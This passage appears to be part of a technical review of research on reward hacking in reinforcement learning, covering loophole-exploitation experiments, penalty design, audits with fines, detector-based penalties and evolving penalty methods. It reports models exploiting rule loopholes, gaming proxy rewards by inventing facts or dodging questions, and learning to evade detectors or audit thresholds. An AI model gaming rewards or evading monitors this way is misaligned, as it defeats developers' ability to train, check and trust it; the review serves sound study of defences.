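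The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan in ordinary prose. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, turns the plan into actions, works out their consequences and adds up the points. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system writes a patch that closes it and adds the patch to the rules. Later plans that break the patch earn nothing. Recall, the share of the real historical amendments for which the model found a matching loophole at some point in training, averaged 61.25% with normal penalties.

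The scoring system includes both gains and penalties. In a social media environment, for example, the penalty is 10 points for having a post removed and 100 for having the account suspended. Liu and colleagues multiplied only the penalties, by 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 or 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but recall stayed largely flat, and the model still found most of the historical loopholes when penalties were 20 times their normal size.

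One likely reason is that the penalties apply to bad outcomes, such as a suspension, and a plan that technically follows the rules may never cause one.

The way SocioHack turns points into rewards may also have weakened the effect of the larger penalties. It ranks the valid plans in each group and bases most of the reward on rank. Suppose one plan gains 60 points with a 10-point penalty, and another gains 30 points with no penalty. The scores are 50 and 30 with normal penalties, 10 and 30 with penalties five times as large, and −140 and 30 with penalties 20 times as large. The order reverses at five times, and increasing the penalties to 20 times does not change the ranks further. Ordinary GRPO has a similar limit. If one of eight otherwise equal answers incurs a penalty, its advantage is −2.65 regardless of the penalty's size.

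Recall also counts a loophole once, no matter how rarely the model uses it, so a penalty could make exploitation less common without changing recall. An untrained model that wrote the same number of plans reached 53.75%, so much of the total didn't depend on training, and a penalty can only act through training. The experiment is good evidence that larger penalties didn't prevent the model from discovering loopholes, but it gives little evidence of how often the trained model would exploit them.

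In three of the historical environments, Liu and colleagues also tried other changes to training:

| Defence | Average recall |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Less random sampling (temperature 0.3 to 0.7) | 0.57 to 0.70 |
| KL penalty (weight 0.001 to 0.5) | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Entropy regularisation, which controls how varied the outputs are | 0.63 to 0.73 |
| Resetting the trained weights every three steps | 0.67 |

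The best recall, 0.57, came from the lowest temperature. Recall in each of these environments changes in steps of 0.1, and the improvement totals four steps across all three, so some of it may be chance. Increasing the KL penalty 500-fold produced no trend, and recall in one environment varied between 0.30 and 0.60 as the penalty rose. A low temperature also makes the plans less varied, and training needs varied plans to find good legitimate ones as well as loopholes.

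Liu and colleagues ask readers to interpret these results "narrowly". They found that standard adjustments to training were not enough in their set-up, but they did not test defences such as human review or monitoring after deployment.

The harshest penalty in SocioHack removes the whole reward when the model breaks a patch. In five environments, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100, adding patches throughout. The model kept finding new loopholes, between 12 and 65 per environment. Many patches blocked only the visible form of the last exploit and left the underlying gap in the rules open.

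### Penalties that pile up

A penalty can also be too large relative to the reward. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) describes training a model with 0.5 billion parameters to write social media posts about news articles. The reward, typically between 0.1 and 0.8, was higher for posts that resembled successful past ones. The system subtracted penalties for faults such as copying the prompt.

After about 100 of the first run's 347 steps, the model was writing eight identical posts for each article, each containing only the title and link. These posts avoided the penalties, but all eight earned the same reward, so training could not push the model towards a better post.

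Krishnan and Evans then penalised posts that were too similar to each other. The model stopped writing identical posts but began repeating phrases within each one, so they penalised that too. As the penalties accumulated, the model started echoing its prompt and then its training instructions. Krishnan and Evans think it had learned to avoid penalties instead of earning rewards.

The arithmetic makes this plausible. If an original post would earn 0.6 but has an even chance of incurring penalties of 0.85, it earns about 0.18 on average, so a dull copy that reliably earns 0.3 is the better choice. The earlier pricing example had the same problem, since a high enough price made doing nothing the best plan.

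Their figures for the total penalty are inconsistent. The individual penalties they list add up to between 0.85 and 1.0, and they first give 0.85 as the original maximum, but then say they reduced the maximum from 2.8 to 0.85. The second account fits their statement that they cut penalties by 60% to 75%, so the list may show the values after the cut. Even a total of 0.85 breaks their own guideline of keeping stacked penalties below half of the typical positive reward, which is 0.4 for a typical reward of 0.8.

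This is a case report on one very small model. Krishnan and Evans changed the prompts as well as the penalties and did not compare runs that differed only in penalty size.

### Rent and the capture index

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, varied both the size of a penalty and how often it applied. They also had a gold reward, so they could measure how much of the proxy reward the policy had really earned. Their terms come from the economics of regulation, where "rent" is income that a firm obtains without producing anything of matching value. The rent of an answer is its proxy reward less its gold reward:

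$$\rho = z_p - z_g.$$

Both scores are standardised on the same set of answers, written before reinforcement learning, so the unit is one standard deviation. The capture index is the share of the gain in proxy reward that gold reward does not back:

$$\mathrm{CI} = 1 - \frac{\Delta z_g}{\Delta z_p}.$$

If training raises the proxy score by 2 and the gold score by 1.2, rent has grown by 0.8 and the capture index is 0.4. An index of 0 means the gold score rose as much as the proxy score, 1 means it didn't change, and anything above 1 means it fell.

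Wang and colleagues used policies and proxy reward models built on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They trained all four combinations of policy and proxy for 600 steps, three times each. The gold reward was the average score from two larger reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. They gave the Qwen proxy less training data so that both proxies were about 80% accurate.

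At the end of training, the capture index was 0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen policies and 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama policies, meaning that 41% to 66% of the proxy gain had no matching gain in gold reward. But gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. In one run it peaked at step 370 and stayed flat while the proxy reward kept rising. Across the runs, gold reward finished at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

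Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. In a single run with one-fifth of the usual penalty, the gold reward fell by 0.067 from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with heavier-than-usual penalties. Gao and colleagues, who saw a clear decline, used no KL penalty.

Some of the rent may come from random noise in the proxies, the milder of the two mechanisms that Gao and colleagues described. The proxies correlated with the gold reward at about 0.71, so noise alone could produce a capture index of about 0.29.

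The rest probably reflects the particular faults of each proxy. The Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident details, and policies trained against it invented facts for at least 97% of questions about things that don't exist. The Llama proxy gave high scores to answers that looked diligent, and policies trained against it often explained how to look something up instead of answering. After reinforcement learning, the share of ordinary factual questions left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% for the Qwen policy and from 21% to 98% for the Llama policy.

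### Audits and fines

To test penalties, Wang and colleagues used the Qwen policy with the Qwen proxy. Each answer had a probability $p$ of being audited. An unaudited answer earned its proxy reward as usual, while an audited one earned

$$R = z_g - F\,\max(0,\ \rho - \tau),$$

where $F$ is the fine per unit of rent and $\tau$ is a tolerance. They set the tolerance so that 90% of the starting model's answers fell below it. An audit therefore replaces the proxy reward with the gold reward and then fines any rent above the tolerance.

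Suppose the tolerance is 0.5 and an answer has a proxy score of 2 and a gold score of 1. Its rent is $2 - 1 = 1$, which exceeds the tolerance by 0.5. If the answer is audited, its reward is $1 - 5 \times 0.5 = -1.5$ with a fine of 5 and −24 with a fine of 50.

Wang and colleagues compared audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20%, with fines of 50, 20 and 5. The probability times the fine is always 1, so the expected fine is the same. A classic model of crime by the economist Gary Becker predicts equal deterrence in such cases. Two judge models from a different family compared the final answers with the starting model's, because the gold reward was now part of training and no longer an independent test:

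| Training | Answers audited | Fine | Win rate | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Rare audits, severe fines | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Frequent audits, mild fines | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Gold reward for every answer | 100% | – | 75.7% | −0.26 |

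Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the improvement came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, and raising the rate from 5% to 20% added only half a point.

The rare audits halved the capture index but hardly changed the win rate. Because the fine penalises rent directly, a lower index under audits is weak evidence that the answers are better.

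Wang and colleagues think severe penalties worked badly partly because they made training erratic. Each step used 512 answers, so a 2% audit rate meant about ten audits. The lowest advantage was −28.7 at that rate, compared with −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 with no audits, so a few heavily penalised answers could dominate an update.

Frequent audits also give the policy better information, because audited answers receive the gold reward. Averaged over the chance of an audit, an answer's expected reward is

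$$z_p - p\,\rho - pF\,\max(0,\ \rho - \tau).$$

The last term is the expected fine, which is the same at all three audit rates. The middle term comes from replacing the proxy with the gold reward, and it is ten times as large at a 20% audit rate as at 2%. In the example, the expected fine is 0.5 at both rates, and the replacement subtracts another 0.2 at 20% and 0.02 at 2%.

The condition without fines partly tested this. At a 5% rate, audits alone raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and adding fines raised it by a further 2.9. Wang and colleagues conclude that deterrence causes most of the effect. However, they ran this control only at 5%, so the effect of fines at 20%, where the gold reward replaces the proxy four times as often, is unknown.

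The fine also contains information, because calculating it requires the gold reward. When $pF = 1$, the expected reward for any answer above the tolerance simplifies to

$$(1+p)\,z_g - p\,z_p + \tau.$$

Above the tolerance, a higher proxy score slightly lowers the expected reward, and only a higher gold score raises it. The fine deters rent by making the gold reward count for the answers that the proxy overrates most. The effect of deterrence is therefore hard to separate, even in principle, from the effect of better information, and a developer needs a trustworthy gold reward to copy the method.

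The targeted audits checked an answer whenever the Qwen proxy scored it much higher than the Llama proxy did. They had the best win rate of any partial audit, but they checked more answers than the intended 5% because the two proxies disagreed more as training went on. Per thousand audits, they improved the win rate by 0.26 points, compared with 0.28 for random audits at 5%. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for a targeted audit, which could be an early sign of the model learning to avoid audits. This excess was 3.6 percentage points larger than under random audits, but the 95% interval for the difference just included zero.

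Two cheaper defences produced worse answers than using no audits. A penalty on length lowered the win rate to 60.4%. Wang and colleagues had chosen its weight in 150-step trials, in which answers stayed close to their original length of about 240 tokens, but by step 600 they had shrunk to 152 tokens. The capture index rose to 0.60, so the policy was still exploiting the reward in other ways. Using the lower of the two proxies' scores gave a win rate of 61.4% and answers of 728 tokens. Coste and colleagues had found that taking the minimum of several reward models reduced over-optimisation, but here both proxies had learned from the same comparisons and may both have overrated long answers. Wang and colleagues ran each defence only twice.

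### Better detectors

Without a gold reward, a developer has to rely on a detector, such as a second model that looks for cheating. Penalising what the detector flags can teach the model being trained to evade detection instead of stopping the cheating, as Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*.

A detector's accuracy matters less than the kind of mistakes it makes. In a coding task, Wong and colleagues compared realistic detectors with simulated ones that started from the correct verdict and reversed it at random in some cases. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked at least as well as realistic ones that were equally or more accurate. A real detector tends to get the same kinds of cases wrong, so a model can learn the pattern, which it can't do when the mistakes are random.

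The model also needs a realistic way to earn the reward honestly. With a simulated detector that was right 90% of the time, Wong and colleagues put the expected reward at 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, assuming honest attempts succeed about 35% of the time. A success is worth 3 points, so if only 10% succeeded, an honest attempt would earn about 0.5 and cheating would have the higher expected reward despite the penalty. In their experiments, adding easier problems to the training data reduced cheating.

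Other experiments also suggest that the quality of the check matters more than the size of the penalty. In *hacktrace* (2026), a penalty of the same form and weight eliminated cheating with one detector but left it common with another. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a small digit-replacement task whose checker looked at only the last two digits. Auditing a random quarter of the answers it accepted and correcting the reward increased correct answers and reduced false ones.

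A check can be useful even if it looks only for specific faults. Dynalize, the method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), looks for faults that the reward model seems to favour. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and their scores. If it finds an undesirable habit that the reward model appears to encourage, it writes a penalty for it. A smaller model checks every answer against all the current penalties, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward. To avoid penalising the same fault twice, the system discards any new penalty that duplicates an existing one.

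Baldo and colleagues trained one model as a counsellor and another to write short stories, and tested both on outside benchmarks:

| Training | Counselling: peak | Counselling: final | Stories: peak | Stories: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Dynalize produced better answers than training without penalties, though the reward model scored them lower. Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The "Okay" opening also spread under Dynalize until a penalty explicitly covered it.

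Dynalize was applied to every answer and could detect faults that the reward model rewarded. The 5% and 20% audits worked under similar conditions, with regular checks by something better than the proxy. The length penalty also applied to every answer, but length is only loosely related to quality.

Baldo and colleagues tested only one penalty weight, so their results don't show how much its size mattered. Dynalize also depends on the larger model detecting a habit in a small sample. Dynalize keeps a new penalty only if the habit appears in answers to at least two of 16 prompts, so it would usually miss a serious fault that occurs once in a thousand answers.
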